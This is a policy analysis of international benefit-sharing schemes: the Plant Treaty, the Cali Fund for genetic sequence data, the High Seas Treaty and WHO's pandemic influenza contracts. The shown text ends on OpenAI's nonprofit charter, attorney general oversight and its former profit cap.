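### The cost to research

Researchers object that the system treats a student collecting beetles too much like a company developing a drug. They complain to governments about the lack of common, simplified rules for research, and users of all kinds struggle with outdated information and slow replies. A delayed permit can make a biologist miss a field season, even if the research will never make money. Some of the lost research would have helped the providing country protect its own species.

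Companies have a similar complaint about cost. Van Vooren and Gevrenova put compliance costs for a large company at several hundred thousand to several million dollars a year, with a few companies spending more than $10 million. The last figure would exceed the roughly $6 million that all the reporting countries together receive in an average year. The estimate comes from their own legal practice, and their firm earns money from this work, so it is not neutral. Even a much lower figure would suggest that lawyers and tracking systems absorb a lot of money that could have gone to the providers.

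Defenders of the rules can point to non-monetary benefits, which are not counted in the payment totals. Fifty-nine countries reported such benefits, mostly shared research results, joint work and training. In Malawi, foreign partners have trained local scientists in genomic analysis and funded graduate students. Researchers from rich countries might have done some of this anyway, but a permit gives the host country a chance to insist on it.

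Exempting researchers from the rules entirely would also create a loophole, because a company could later commercialize what a university had collected for free. Several countries have tried to make research easier without giving up control. Malaysia lets non-commercial researchers submit a sworn declaration instead of negotiating a full benefit-sharing agreement. Uruguay has a free online procedure for members of its national research system, and Costa Rica is considering a bill that would require consent only for commercial access. Delegates were still negotiating simplified research procedures in August 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 10 August 2026* (2026).

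These simpler procedures work only if researchers must return to negotiate before they move from basic research to commercial use. Spain has a version of this for health and food emergencies, which it has used once. It can grant immediate access on the condition that the user negotiates terms six months later, and a user who fails to do so must hand over any net profits from the provisional period.

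## Genetic resources: pooled funds and voluntary company payments

Country-by-country contracts work poorly when a product has many origins. A modern wheat variety can have ancestors from dozens of countries, and a drug company can compare thousands of gene sequences without handling a plant. With a pooled fund, nobody has to trace each contribution. Users pay into one account, and the fund spends the money under rules governments agreed on. The Plant Treaty created a fund like this for crops in the 2000s, and the Cali Fund for genetic data opened in February 2025, but companies have paid very little into either.

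### The Plant Treaty's standard contract

The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, usually called the Plant Treaty, took effect in 2004 under the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). It has more than 150 members, including the United States. They share samples of 64 food crops and forage plants, including wheat, rice and potatoes but not soybeans or tomatoes. Anyone who wants a sample for research or breeding signs the Standard Material Transfer Agreement, a contract whose terms the members fixed in 2006, so the provider and recipient don't have to negotiate. Gene banks have sent out more than six million samples under this contract.

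A company must pay when it sells seed of a variety that incorporates material from the pool and stops other breeders from using that variety in their own work. A patent usually has this effect. Plant breeders' rights, a weaker form of protection common in Europe, generally let competitors use a protected variety to breed new ones. The contract encourages but does not require payment from companies that rely on these rights, on the theory that leaving a variety open to other breeders is already a form of sharing.

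The compulsory rate is 1.1 percent of sales after a 30 percent deduction. If a company sells $10 million of seed a year from a patented wheat variety, the deduction leaves $7 million and the company owes $77,000. If it protected the same variety only with breeders' rights, it would owe nothing.

Companies can instead pay 0.5 percent of their sales of every variety of the crop for ten years, whether or not they restrict breeding. With $40 million in total wheat seed sales, the company would pay $200,000 a year. That is cheaper than the ordinary rate only if restricted varieties from the pool make up more than 65 percent of its wheat sales, a share few companies would expect to reach.

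The contract also addresses the problem that made Ethiopia's teff agreement fail, which was that companies that had never signed it carried on the business. A company that transfers a patent on a variety bred from the pool must transfer the payment duty with it, and anyone who receives the original sample from the company must accept the same contract.

### FAO's right to enforce the contract

The provider of a sample is usually a public gene bank. It would gain nothing by suing, because the money goes to the treaty's Benefit-sharing Fund, which pays for crop conservation and farming projects in developing countries. The contract therefore gives rights to a third-party beneficiary, a role FAO agreed to fill on behalf of the treaty's members. FAO can demand information from both sides and start a dispute. If negotiation and mediation fail, it can take the company to binding arbitration, under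 International Chamber of Commerce rules unless the parties choose others.

This arrangement solves several problems a country would face in suing over seabed royalties. A single organization holds the claim for all the beneficiaries and doesn't have to prove that it suffered a loss. The company accepted the forum when it signed.

FAO is not known to have used its power to take a company to arbitration. That power depends on information the company controls. Companies report their own sales, and the breeder's records may be the only evidence that a new variety descends from a gene-bank sample.

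### What seed companies have paid

The Dutch vegetable breeder Nunhems made the first substantial company payment in 2018, about $119,000 for ten varieties. By the early 2020s, payments under the contract totaled only a few hundred thousand dollars. The fund had received more than $25 million in total, mostly from governments. Norway, for example, contributes each year an amount equal to 0.1 percent of the value of seed sold in the country.

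These figures don't show that seed companies are breaking their contracts. Breeding a variety can take more than a decade, and large companies can use their own collections instead of the pool. Companies can also lawfully avoid having to pay by leaving a variety open to other breeders. The trigger for compulsory payment is too narrow to raise much money, even if FAO enforced it better.

Members have tried since 2013 to replace the 2006 payment terms. The main proposal was a subscription, under which companies would pay a small percentage of all their seed sales for access to the whole pool. Talks collapsed in 2019, partly over payment rates and digital sequence information (DSI), the genetic data that companies can use without a physical sample. A second attempt ended in Lima in November 2025 without agreement on the reform package, so the 2006 terms still apply.

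### Who should pay into the Cali Fund

The Cali Fund deals with DSI directly. The biodiversity convention's COP16 conference in Cali, Colombia, adopted the fund's founding decision in November 2024. The decision covers seven sectors: pharmaceuticals, nutraceuticals (food products sold for their health benefits), cosmetics, plant and animal breeding, biotechnology, sequencing equipment, and information services related to DSI, including AI.

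A company in one of these sectors should contribute if its three-year averages exceed two of three thresholds: $20 million in total assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The Cali Fund's *MPTF Office Generic Annual Narrative Report* gives the "indicative" rate as 1 percent of profit or 0.1 percent of revenue.

AstraZeneca, the British drug company, is far above the thresholds. Dwyer (2025), in *Revealed*, puts its 2024 revenue at $54 billion and its pre-tax profit at $8.7 billion. It would contribute $54 million based on revenue or $87 million based on profit. Makowska-Curran (2026), in *From global biodiversity commitments to local action*, treats this as a "minimum rule", under which the company pays the smaller amount. AstraZeneca would therefore contribute $54 million, about 0.6 percent of its pre-tax profit.

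The two bases produce the same payment when profit is 10 percent of revenue. Companies with higher margins, like AstraZeneca, would pay on revenue, and those with lower margins would pay on profit. A company with $60 million in sales, $30 million in assets and $1 million in profit would owe only $10,000. If it made a loss the next year, it would owe nothing.

| | Plant Treaty | Cali Fund |
|---|---|---|
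| Who pays | Companies that signed the standard contract | Large companies in seven sectors |
| Trigger | Sale of a variety that others cannot breed from | Exceeding two of the three size thresholds |
| Amount | 0.77 percent of that variety's total sales | 1 percent of the company's profit or 0.1 percent of its revenue |
| Legal force | Binding contract | Recommendation |
| Who can demand payment | FAO, through arbitration | Nobody |

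The Cali Fund has a much broader base and a formula that is easier to audit, but the decision says only that companies "should" pay. Many African and Latin American governments wanted a binding rule, and Dwyer reports that informal negotiating texts included "shall" and "will" before "should" replaced them.

### $7,085 in twenty months

The fund's designers suggested it might collect $1 billion a year. By October 20, 2026, it had received $7,085 from three companies, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The British companies Prozomix and TierraViva AI gave $5,000 and $1,000, and E-BIOM of Belgium gave $1,085. Two other companies had pledged another $3,571.

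The money may not have come from companies that are expected to pay under the decision. At the indicative rates, a $5,000 payment corresponds to $500,000 in profit or $5 million in revenue, each a tenth of the relevant threshold. Prozomix could have exceeded the other two thresholds or paid less than the full rate, but it seems more likely to be a small company that made a goodwill payment.

Officials had invited the large companies individually. Emails that Dwyer obtained under Britain's freedom of information law show that officials asked AstraZeneca in December 2024 whether it wanted to be an early contributor. The company said it was still assessing its position and later declined a meeting about making the first payments. GSK, another British drug company, said it was waiting for clarification on several points. The fund opened in February 2025 without a contribution from either company.

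The Cali Fund could not set up its own secretariat in 2025 for lack of money, so staff borrowed from the biodiversity convention ran it part-time. Germany, Norway, the United Kingdom and the European Union have helped pay its start-up costs. As with the Plant Treaty, governments have so far paid most of the cost of a system meant to collect money from companies.

### The companies' reasons

Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a think tank in Paris, told AFP that a company may ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. AstraZeneca's $54 million contribution would be a small part of its profit, but its managers would still have to explain to shareholders why the company paid when its rivals did not. Pakhi Das of the environmental group Plant-for-the-Planet said that no country had a law encouraging contributions to the fund or was discussing one.

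The drug industry is partly responsible for this problem. Before COP16, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry asked the British government to delay a decision on the fund or, failing that, to support a voluntary fund. In March 2025 it urged Britain to discourage countries from putting the decision into national law, arguing that conflicting rules would further weaken the incentives to pay. A single company can reasonably complain that its rivals pay nothing, but the complaint is much less persuasive from an industry that opposed making all companies pay.

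A better objection is that companies could be charged twice for the same data. Brazil, India and Malaysia have extended their national access laws to DSI, as Makowska-Curran notes, although enforcement against users of public databases is limited. A company could pay the Cali Fund and then face a claim from one of these countries. The fund is supposed to issue certificates to contributors, but companies want assurance that national authorities will accept them. Governments could solve most of this problem by deducting national payments for DSI from what a company owes the fund, or the other way round.

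Vishaish Uppal of WWF-India says companies also want safeguards on how the fund will use their money. The concern is fair, because the fund has no permanent secretariat and no final formula for dividing its income. But it does not explain why there have been almost no payments, because contributors could insist that the fund hold their money until the formula is ready. The fund also needs income to hire the staff who would provide the safeguards.

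GSK told British officials that a payment based on revenue would be "disproportionate" and could hold back new medicines and vaccines. The objection has some merit, because a company that makes 5 percent of its revenue from products developed with DSI would pay at the same rate as one that makes 95 percent. But separating the two kinds of revenue would require tracing data through years of research, and companies would have an incentive to report a low figure. GSK preferred a subscription for database users, priced by company size.

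Consultants for the British government compared a levy on profits or revenues with a flat fee and a subscription. They expected all three to do some harm to innovation, but found that a mandatory levy on profits would do the least. That counts against the claim that a subscription would be gentler, although GSK's objection was to a levy on revenue, not profits. The consultants estimated that a 1 percent levy on the profits of large British companies that depend on DSI would raise about $85 million a year.

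Most of these objections would also apply to a compulsory fund, and companies regularly pay taxes they consider badly designed. The more basic reason for the Cali Fund's low receipts is that nothing happens to a company that ignores it. The company can still use the databases for free, no permit depends on payment, and nobody can sue. Flu vaccine makers do pay into a World Health Organization fund, under a scheme that ties payment to their access to virus samples.

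### How much the fund could raise

Makowska-Curran, a researcher at the London School of Economics, made the first worldwide estimate of payments to the fund based on individual companies' accounts. The study applied the fund's thresholds and rates to companies in the seven sectors and found 21,690 that qualified, in 100 countries. It then calculated what they would pay if all of them complied and under scenarios in which participation varied by sector.

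| | Full compliance | "Realistic" voluntary participation |
|---|---|---|
| Annual contributions | $3.6 billion | $929 million |
| Share from pharmaceuticals | 26.3 percent | 49.6 percent |
| Share from information services and AI | 25.2 percent | 11.1 percent |

The study's estimate for Norway, $24.7 million under full compliance, is almost identical to an earlier estimate of $24.8 million by the consultancy Menon Economics, which is good evidence that the company data and the calculation are sound. The assumptions about voluntary participation are much harder to check. Reaching $929 million would take about $460 million a year from drug companies, and no major drug company has contributed so far. Makowska-Curran acknowledges that participation in voluntary schemes usually starts low and that the estimate will be too high for the early years. Even so, "realistic" seems too generous for a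 scheme with no penalty for staying out.

The full-compliance figure is more useful because it shows how much a law could raise. The 100 largest contributors would supply 27.6 percent of the total, or about $1 billion a year. A few governments with large drug and technology industries could therefore raise most of the money the fund's designers hoped for without collecting from thousands of smaller companies. The estimate leaves out American companies because the United States is not a party to the convention. Their contributions could add a great deal, but the US government is unlikely to require them.

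The fund's income would also vary from year to year, because many companies have profits close to zero and would owe payments in some years but not others. In the study, 17 percent of eligible companies switched payment basis between the years used to test their size and 2023. Drug companies would be steadier contributors because most would pay on revenue, but the fund would then depend heavily on the industry that has objected most.

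### How the formula moves money between regions

The 2024 decision named three criteria for dividing the money: biodiversity, the geographic origin of the genetic data, and countries' needs. The fund exists to share benefits with the countries where the data originated, but Makowska-Curran found that dividing the money by origin alone would do the opposite of what most supporters want. A group made up mostly of developed countries would receive 47.8 percent and African countries 6.4 percent. Public databases hold much more material from wealthy countries with large research programs than from countries where few scientists have had money for sequencing.

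Thirty-three countries switch between gaining and losing depending on how the three criteria are weighted. The weights also affect how much a country gains. Canada receives slightly more than its companies pay in when the criteria count equally, but it becomes the largest net recipient in the world when only origin counts.

A less visible choice, whether the formula adds or multiplies the scores, can also change each country's share, even when the criteria and weights stay the same. For example, with two equally weighted criteria, one country might score 0.9 for biodiversity and 0.1 for need, while another scores 0.5 for both. Adding gives each a total of 1, so they split the money equally. Multiplying gives 0.09 and 0.25, so the second country gets about 74 percent.

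A fund must also choose one of several ways to put measures such as national income and numbers of species on a common scale before combining them. In the study, these two technical choices together moved up to 13.3 percentage points of the money away from Western countries without changing any stated weight. A committee could present either choice as a minor mathematical detail, so governments should ask to see the resulting payments before they approve a formula.

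With an additive formula and equal weights, Africa would gain $140 million a year after subtracting what its own companies paid, and Latin America and the Caribbean would gain $90 million. The Western and Asia-Pacific groups would each pay over $300 million more than they received. The fund's supporters intended money to move in roughly this direction, although the amounts depend on the optimistic estimate of voluntary payments.

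### What COP17 left for 2028

The convention's next conference, COP17, ended in Yerevan, Armenia, on October 31, 2026. DSI was among the issues that needed last-minute consultations, according to Power Shift Africa's *Biodiversity*. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries signed off on all the major negotiating texts. The terms described here come from the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, the draft that the conference's president submitted, so the adopted wording may differ.

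The president's text reaffirms the rates of 1 percent of profit or 0.1 percent of revenue and keeps them indicative. It creates a working group, if money is available, to make recommendations to COP18 in Ecuador in 2028. It also includes a request for views on what "direct and indirect use" of DSI means, although the fund has been asking users to pay since early 2025. Another request is about possible payments based on particular products and services, which would partly address GSK's objection.

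On double payment, the draft lets the fund's steering committee issue annual certificates to companies that contribute money. But it does not change national access laws, and it includes a question for governments about what they would have to do to give the certificates legal effect. A company that paid in 2027 could get a certificate without knowing whether Brazil would accept it.

The final formula for dividing the money would also wait until 2028. Before then, the steering committee could distribute money only if the fund reached $150 million, more than 21,000 times what it had in October. Even if AstraZeneca and GSK both paid in full, their contributions of about $54 million and $40 million would not be enough. The first $150 million would go to these recipients:

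| Recipients | Basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible countries | Equal shares | $15 million |
| Eligible countries | Lower national income per head | $7.5 million |
| Eligible countries | Biodiversity index | $52.5 million |
| Indigenous peoples and local communities in developing countries and transition economies | Divided between countries by the same three criteria | $67.5 million |
| Indigenous peoples and local communities in developed countries | Reserved share | $7.5 million |

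Developing countries and those with economies in transition are eligible. The interim formula gives no weight to where the data came from, which avoids the result Makowska-Curran warned about. It also reserves a fixed half of the money for Indigenous peoples and local communities. The draft would allow the fund to pay them directly through institutions they choose, if national law permits.

These spending rules are sensible, but the fund doesn't have the money to spend. The draft does nothing to make companies pay, although governments can still pass their own laws. If Britain sent the fund the proceeds of the levy described in the consultants' report, they would provide more than half of the $150 million in the levy's first year. The convention's closing press release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), announced nearly $2 billion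 in new biodiversity funding from other sources and did not mention the Cali Fund.

### On the high seas, governments pay first

A newer treaty, the agreement on biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction (known as the BBNJ agreement or High Seas Treaty), does not depend on voluntary company payments. It took effect on January 17, 2026, and covers marine genetic resources, such as a deep-sea sponge with a useful enzyme, and the DSI derived from them. No country owns these organisms, so no government can sell access to them as Ethiopia can with its plants.

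Under Article 14, developed countries that have joined the treaty "shall" pay into a special fund each year, and each country's payment equals half of what it owes toward the treaty's ordinary budget. If that budget were $10 million a year and developed countries covered 70 percent of it, the fund would receive $3.5 million a year. No one can calculate the real amounts until the members adopt a budget, and the treaty requires them to hold their first meeting by January 2027.

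The debtor and the formula are clear, and the duty does not depend on a company finding a drug or admitting that it used a particular sequence. The treaty also adopts the dispute procedures of the law of the sea convention, so a member could bring a claim against another that refused to pay. But the contribution is not tied to how much anyone earns from marine life. If companies began making billions from deep-sea enzymes, the fund would receive the same amount until members changed the rule, and taxpayers would still pay it.

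The members can replace these contributions with payments tied to use, such as milestone payments, a percentage of product sales or a fee based on a country's overall level of activity. If they cannot reach consensus, a three-quarters majority can decide, so a single country cannot block a new system as it can in the seabed authority's Finance Committee. A country that dislikes the new system can delay its own switch by up to four years, but must keep making the original contributions in the meantime.

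The agreement also creates some of the records that such payments would need. Researchers must give notice before they collect samples, and each collection gets an identifier meant to stay with the material and its data. A company's home government could later use the identifier to trace a product to a sample from the high seas. The United States signed the agreement in 2023 but has not ratified it, which leaves a large gap in the system.

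## Virus samples: supply contracts signed before a pandemic

Makers of flu vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests have paid $350 million into the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework, a World Health Organization (WHO) scheme adopted in 2011. By comparison, the Cali Fund had received $7,085 by October 2026. The PIP Framework also uses contracts to reserve part of the vaccine that companies will produce in the next flu pandemic. No company has had to deliver that vaccine yet, because the last flu pandemic was in 2009.

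### Indonesia's refusal

Flu viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need recent samples. National laboratories send samples to a WHO network, now called the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS), which selects strains for vaccines and passes them to manufacturers. Before 2011, the manufacturers owed nothing to the countries that supplied the viruses.

In the mid-2000s, the H5N1 bird flu virus was killing people in Indonesia, and scientists feared that it would start to spread easily between humans. Around the beginning of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples to WHO after learning that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Most Indonesians probably could not have afforded the vaccine. The government claimed sovereignty over the virus and began talks with the American company Baxter about exchanging samples for help with vaccines.

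Withholding samples endangered people, including Indonesians, because it could delay the discovery of a more contagious strain. But Indonesia had a strong complaint about the vaccines, and nobody else could supply the newest Indonesian viruses. In May 2007, WHO's members told its director-general to find ways to distribute pandemic vaccines more fairly.

The 2009 H1N1 pandemic supported Indonesia's argument, because rich countries bought most of the early vaccine. Australia told its manufacturer, CSL, to meet domestic needs before exporting to the United States, and the United States delayed its promised donations until Americans at high risk had access. WHO eventually distributed 78 million donated doses. Its members unanimously adopted the PIP Framework in 2011.

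### How the annual payment works

According to WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*, a progress report for 2024, the companies that use GISRS pay an annual cash "partnership contribution". The Framework sets the total at half the network's running costs. WHO put those costs at about $56.5 million in 2010, so the industry's share is about $28 million a year. Most of the money pays for preparation in developing countries, such as better laboratories, and WHO keeps some for emergencies.

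WHO divides the bill using each company's average sales of flu products over three recent years and the most recent pandemic year. In 2012, the smallest companies owed $2,799 each and Novartis owed $2.8 million. Roche, GlaxoSmithKline (now GSK) and Sanofi Pasteur owed $6.16 million each, together about two-thirds of the total. These amounts fit a points system in which a small company has one point, Novartis has 1,000 and each of the three largest has 2,200.

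Because the total is fixed, a company that understates its sales shifts part of the cost to its competitors, who have a reason to object. The drawback is that the total doesn't grow with the industry. If flu vaccine sales doubled, the companies would still owe $28 million between them, and inflation has reduced the value of that sum since 2012.

WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that the scheme has collected $350 million and supported 86 countries. At the formula's $28 million a year, companies would have owed $392 million for 2012 to 2025, so WHO has collected roughly 89 percent of the expected amount. The true rate could be somewhat higher if some companies were still paying their latest bills when WHO calculated the total.

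The high payment rate is surprising, because the Framework is a resolution of WHO's members, not a treaty or a contract with the companies, and WHO would probably struggle to sue a company that refused to pay. But manufacturers depend on GISRS every year, since it also tracks the strains for seasonal vaccines, and few would want a public dispute with WHO, which runs it. The payments are also small for a large manufacturer. Sanofi sells well over $1 billion of flu vaccine a year, so a $6 million payment is less than 1 percent of that. A company deciding whether to send the Cali Fund $54 million, with no continuing relationship to protect, has much less reason to pay.

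### Reserving a share of future vaccine

The supply contract is called Standard Material Transfer Agreement 2, or SMTA2. When a GISRS laboratory sends a potentially pandemic flu virus to an outside user, the shipment includes a notice that the recipient must sign an SMTA2. WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* describes the resulting commitments as legally binding. Universities and small biotechnology companies must sign too, but they choose from different commitments.

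A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must accept at least two of the six options in WHO's 2011 template:

- donate at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced
- reserve at least 10 percent for WHO to buy at affordable prices
- donate an agreed number of antiviral treatments
- reserve an agreed number of antiviral treatments at affordable prices
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms
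- grant licenses without royalties, either to those manufacturers or to WHO

A footnote allows WHO to negotiate the vaccine percentages within a range of 5 to 20 percent. The words "real time" in the template matter as much as the percentage. If a factory makes 10 million doses a week and has promised to donate 8 percent, WHO should get 800,000 doses that week, while richer customers receive theirs. In 2009, WHO mostly had to wait for doses those customers could spare.

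Nine vaccine makers had signed by the middle of the 2010s, on these terms:

| Company | Donated | Reserved for purchase | Total share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanofi Pasteur | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |
| Novartis | 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| GlaxoSmithKline | 7.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| MedImmune (AstraZeneca) | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| Serum Institute of India, Sinovac and three others | 8% | 2% | 10% |

Only Novartis agreed to donate the standard 10 percent. Eight of the nine companies reserved less for purchase than the template's minimum of 5 percent, and none of the nine agreed to license its technology. WHO negotiated from a weak position because it wanted as many manufacturers as possible to sign, and each could delay. Another nine vaccine makers were using GISRS without a supply contract. Roche, which made the antiviral drug Tamiflu, had no supply contract either, though it was one of the three largest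 cash contributors.

WHO has now signed more than 100 of these contracts. Most must be with test makers, universities and other users, because researchers working for WHO counted only 24 makers of pandemic flu vaccine in the mid-2010s. The contracts secure about 11 percent of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antivirals and 250,000 diagnostic kits. At the 2015 capacity of about 6.4 billion vaccine doses a year, 11 percent would be 700 million doses, enough to protect 350 million people, or about 4 percent of the world's population, with two doses each. WHO would have to pay for some of these doses.

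Some companies may be able to avoid signing by getting a virus directly from a country, as Baxter hoped to do in Indonesia, or by designing a vaccine from a published gene sequence. WHO's members partly closed this gap in 2019 with an amendment, reproduced in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2022), under which companies that use the virus material indirectly must also sign in some circumstances. A company that uses only a sequence from outside the network would still be difficult to catch.

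WHO is a party to each contract, so it can enforce the contract if a company breaks it, without needing third-party rights like FAO's under the Plant Treaty. The template provides for binding arbitration if negotiation fails. It leaves WHO and each company to negotiate the governing law, liability, termination and force majeure, the clause that excuses a company when events beyond its control prevent delivery.

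### What happened to COVAX's orders

COVAX was the international program that bought Covid-19 vaccines for poorer countries. WHO ran it with Gavi, which finances vaccines, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations. The program aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. Its most important early supplier was the Serum Institute of India, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under license.

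By late March 2021, the Serum Institute had supplied COVAX with about 28 million doses. As infections rose fast in India, the government stopped approving most vaccine exports. COVAX had expected up to 90 million more doses from the company in March and April, but exports to the program resumed only in late November. COVAX had aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, and it delivered its billionth in mid-January 2022.

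India had sent vaccines abroad before the surge, and its hospitals then ran out of oxygen. Few governments would have kept exporting in that situation. A severe flu pandemic would put every country with a vaccine factory under similar pressure just when WHO's contracts fall due.

Export restrictions were only one of COVAX's problems. It also raised money too late to compete with rich countries that had already placed large orders, and factories produced less than planned. The flu contracts should reduce these last two problems. They are signed before anyone knows which virus will cause the pandemic, and they promise WHO a percentage of production, so WHO shares any shortfall with the other customers. If a factory makes half as much vaccine as planned, WHO gets half as many doses but the same percentage.

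The contracts provide much less protection against governments. The agreements with the first nine companies excuse delays caused by an embargo, a requisition or other acts of government. The Serum Institute is one of the nine, so if India stopped exports again during a flu pandemic, the company could miss its deliveries to WHO without breaking its contract. WHO has asked member states to assure it that they would let the doses leave, but a government could go back on that assurance in an emergency.

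Other customers also have claims on the same factories. The British government reserved capacity for pandemic flu vaccine at Seqirus, which had taken over Novartis's flu vaccine business, under the UKHSA's *Agreement for the reservation of manufacturing capacity* (2023). The European Commission has reserved capacity for up to 325 million vaccines a year for Covid-like emergencies, according to Zawya's *EU secures vaccine deals with Pfizer and others for future pandemic*. These deals do not necessarily conflict with WHO's share, but they would if a factory making 10 million doses a week had promised 9.5 million to its own government and 1 million to WHO. The government could then block shipments, while WHO could only begin arbitration.

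Arbitration would probably produce money rather than timely doses. Gavi paid the American company Novavax almost $700 million in advance for Covid-19 vaccine that COVAX mostly never received. Each side accused the other of breaking the agreement, and Gavi went to arbitration. In 2024, they settled for up to $475 million over several years. That was a respectable result for Gavi's finances, but it came about three years after people needed the vaccine.

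WHO is safer with contracts in many countries than COVAX was with one dominant early supplier, because no single government could block all of its supply. Keeping some finished vaccine outside the producing countries would also help, but manufacturers can't make a well-matched vaccine until they know the pandemic strain. A binding promise from the exporting government not to block deliveries would address the problem more directly, and promises to export AI services would need the same government commitment.

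### The Pandemic Agreement would double the share

WHO's members adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025. Article 12 extends the PIP approach to other diseases with pandemic potential through a system for pathogen access and benefit-sharing. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they produce them. They would donate at least 10 percent of production, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20 percent at affordable prices.

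The 20 percent figure appeared in the February 2023 draft, with the same split of 10 percent donated and 10 percent sold. Knowledge Ecology International's *Article 10 of zero draft Benefit Sharing Opens Source Dividend* (2023) pointed out that it was only one of several options in that draft. The final Agreement makes the commitment firmer but still applies it only to "participating" manufacturers. Negotiators left the rules on who participates, and what they must sign, to an annex.

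Under an EU proposal for the annex, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the duty would begin when WHO declares a pandemic emergency and last as long as the declaration. This is a good trigger because the manufacturer doesn't control it. Companies could also meet the target through partners, including by voluntarily licensing their technology.

### The argument over contracts

*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that in December 2025 more than 80 countries proposed draft standard contracts under which companies would accept defined benefit-sharing duties before receiving pathogens or data. The EU and other industrialized countries objected to contracts that would apply in full from the earliest stages of research, arguing that they could slow research, burden small companies and push users to get pathogens elsewhere.

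Under the African countries' "federated" model, countries or regional centers would control samples and data. Before getting access, a manufacturer would have to accept the center's conditions for using the data and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. The EU's "hybrid" model would connect existing laboratories and databases, with more flexible conditions for different users.

*Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the EU opposes the standard contracts and that its chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has criticized a "transactional approach". But Buder finds legally binding contracts in both models, so the disagreement seems to be about when the duties begin and how much a company can negotiate. The flu contracts show why these details matter. WHO's template set a standard donation of 10 percent, but almost every company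 negotiated a lower figure.

An earlier EU proposal left a larger gap. *SC comments on EU Proposal on PABS of 17 October 2025* (2025), from South Centre, a think tank run by developing countries, criticized the proposal for not requiring traceable access to gene sequences or enforceable terms for later users. A university could have downloaded a sequence and passed it to a company that had made no commitments.

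Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, doubts that controlling access to pathogens can enforce a duty to share benefits. Several countries may have the same pathogen, and proving which sequence a manufacturer used may be impractical. Love, who works for Knowledge Ecology International, which campaigns for access to medicines, would tie that duty to the authorization and sale of pandemic products. Governments already control both, so it would no longer matter where the company got its data.

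Covid-19 supports Love's criticism. Moderna designed its vaccine from a sequence that Chinese scientists had posted online and did not need a physical sample. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Pakistan answered in the November 2026 talks that having a sequence available somewhere is different from having fast, lawful and traceable access to it. That is true, and companies value legal certainty, but a company in a hurry might still use the free sequence.

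Love's alternative also has a weakness. A health ministry is unlikely to refuse a lifesaving vaccine during a pandemic because the manufacturer hasn't signed a contract. Governments would need to impose the condition earlier, perhaps when they license a manufacturer or sign an advance purchase deal. The countries with the richest markets would also have to take part, since they have the most influence over manufacturers, but the United States left WHO in January 2026. Manufacturers would find it harder to escape access contracts and sales conditions together than either one alone.

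Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026. WHO's members gave them another year and, as Buder notes, added developing legally binding contracts to their mandate. The September round ended without consensus. After the November round, countries still intended to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

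Countries cannot sign or ratify the Agreement until the annex is ready, according to WHO, and the Agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The annex may also exclude influenza viruses. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes a note in the negotiating text that lists this as a question for further talks. If the annex excludes them, WHO will still depend on the PIP contracts for its share of pandemic flu vaccine.

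## OpenAI and Anthropic: company charters, charity law and trustees

Unlike the Outer Space Treaty and the Cali Fund, OpenAI's commitment to benefit humanity has an official enforcer. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its certificate of incorporation dedicated its property to developing AI for the public and ruled out private gain, and a later version defined its purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. This is a charitable purpose, so it binds the directors.

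Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, can take the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit to court if they ignore its purpose. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under state law the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The beneficiaries depend on the nonprofit's stated purpose, so if OpenAI had been set up to run a museum, Jennings would represent the museum's visitors. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has a parallel role because California law also covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets there.

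The attorneys general don't depend on OpenAI for their budgets, whereas the body supervising Intelsat depended on that company for its budget after privatization. But Delaware's voters elect its attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and a farmer in Malawi can ask her to sue but can't make her do it. Her authority over charities also covers only the nonprofit, so she can use it to influence the business only through how the nonprofit's directors exercise their control.

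### The profit cap

In 2019 OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, so it created a subsidiary that could take money from investors but limited their returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. Any further profit on that investment would go to the nonprofit.

The cap came closer to a benefit-sharing rule than anything else OpenAI has adopted. It specified who had to pay, when and how much, and the nonprofit receiving the money could enforce its rights as the subsidiary's controlling owner. Windfall clauses apply a similar idea by contract. The cap's main gap was that no rule required the nonprofit to pass the money on to anyone in particular.

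OpenAI said in May 2025 that it would drop the caps, and in October it replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), a follow-up to the coalition's earlier open letter, the nonprofit had held about 2 percent of the equity plus the right to all profits above the caps. The restructuring gave it 26 percent of the equity, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

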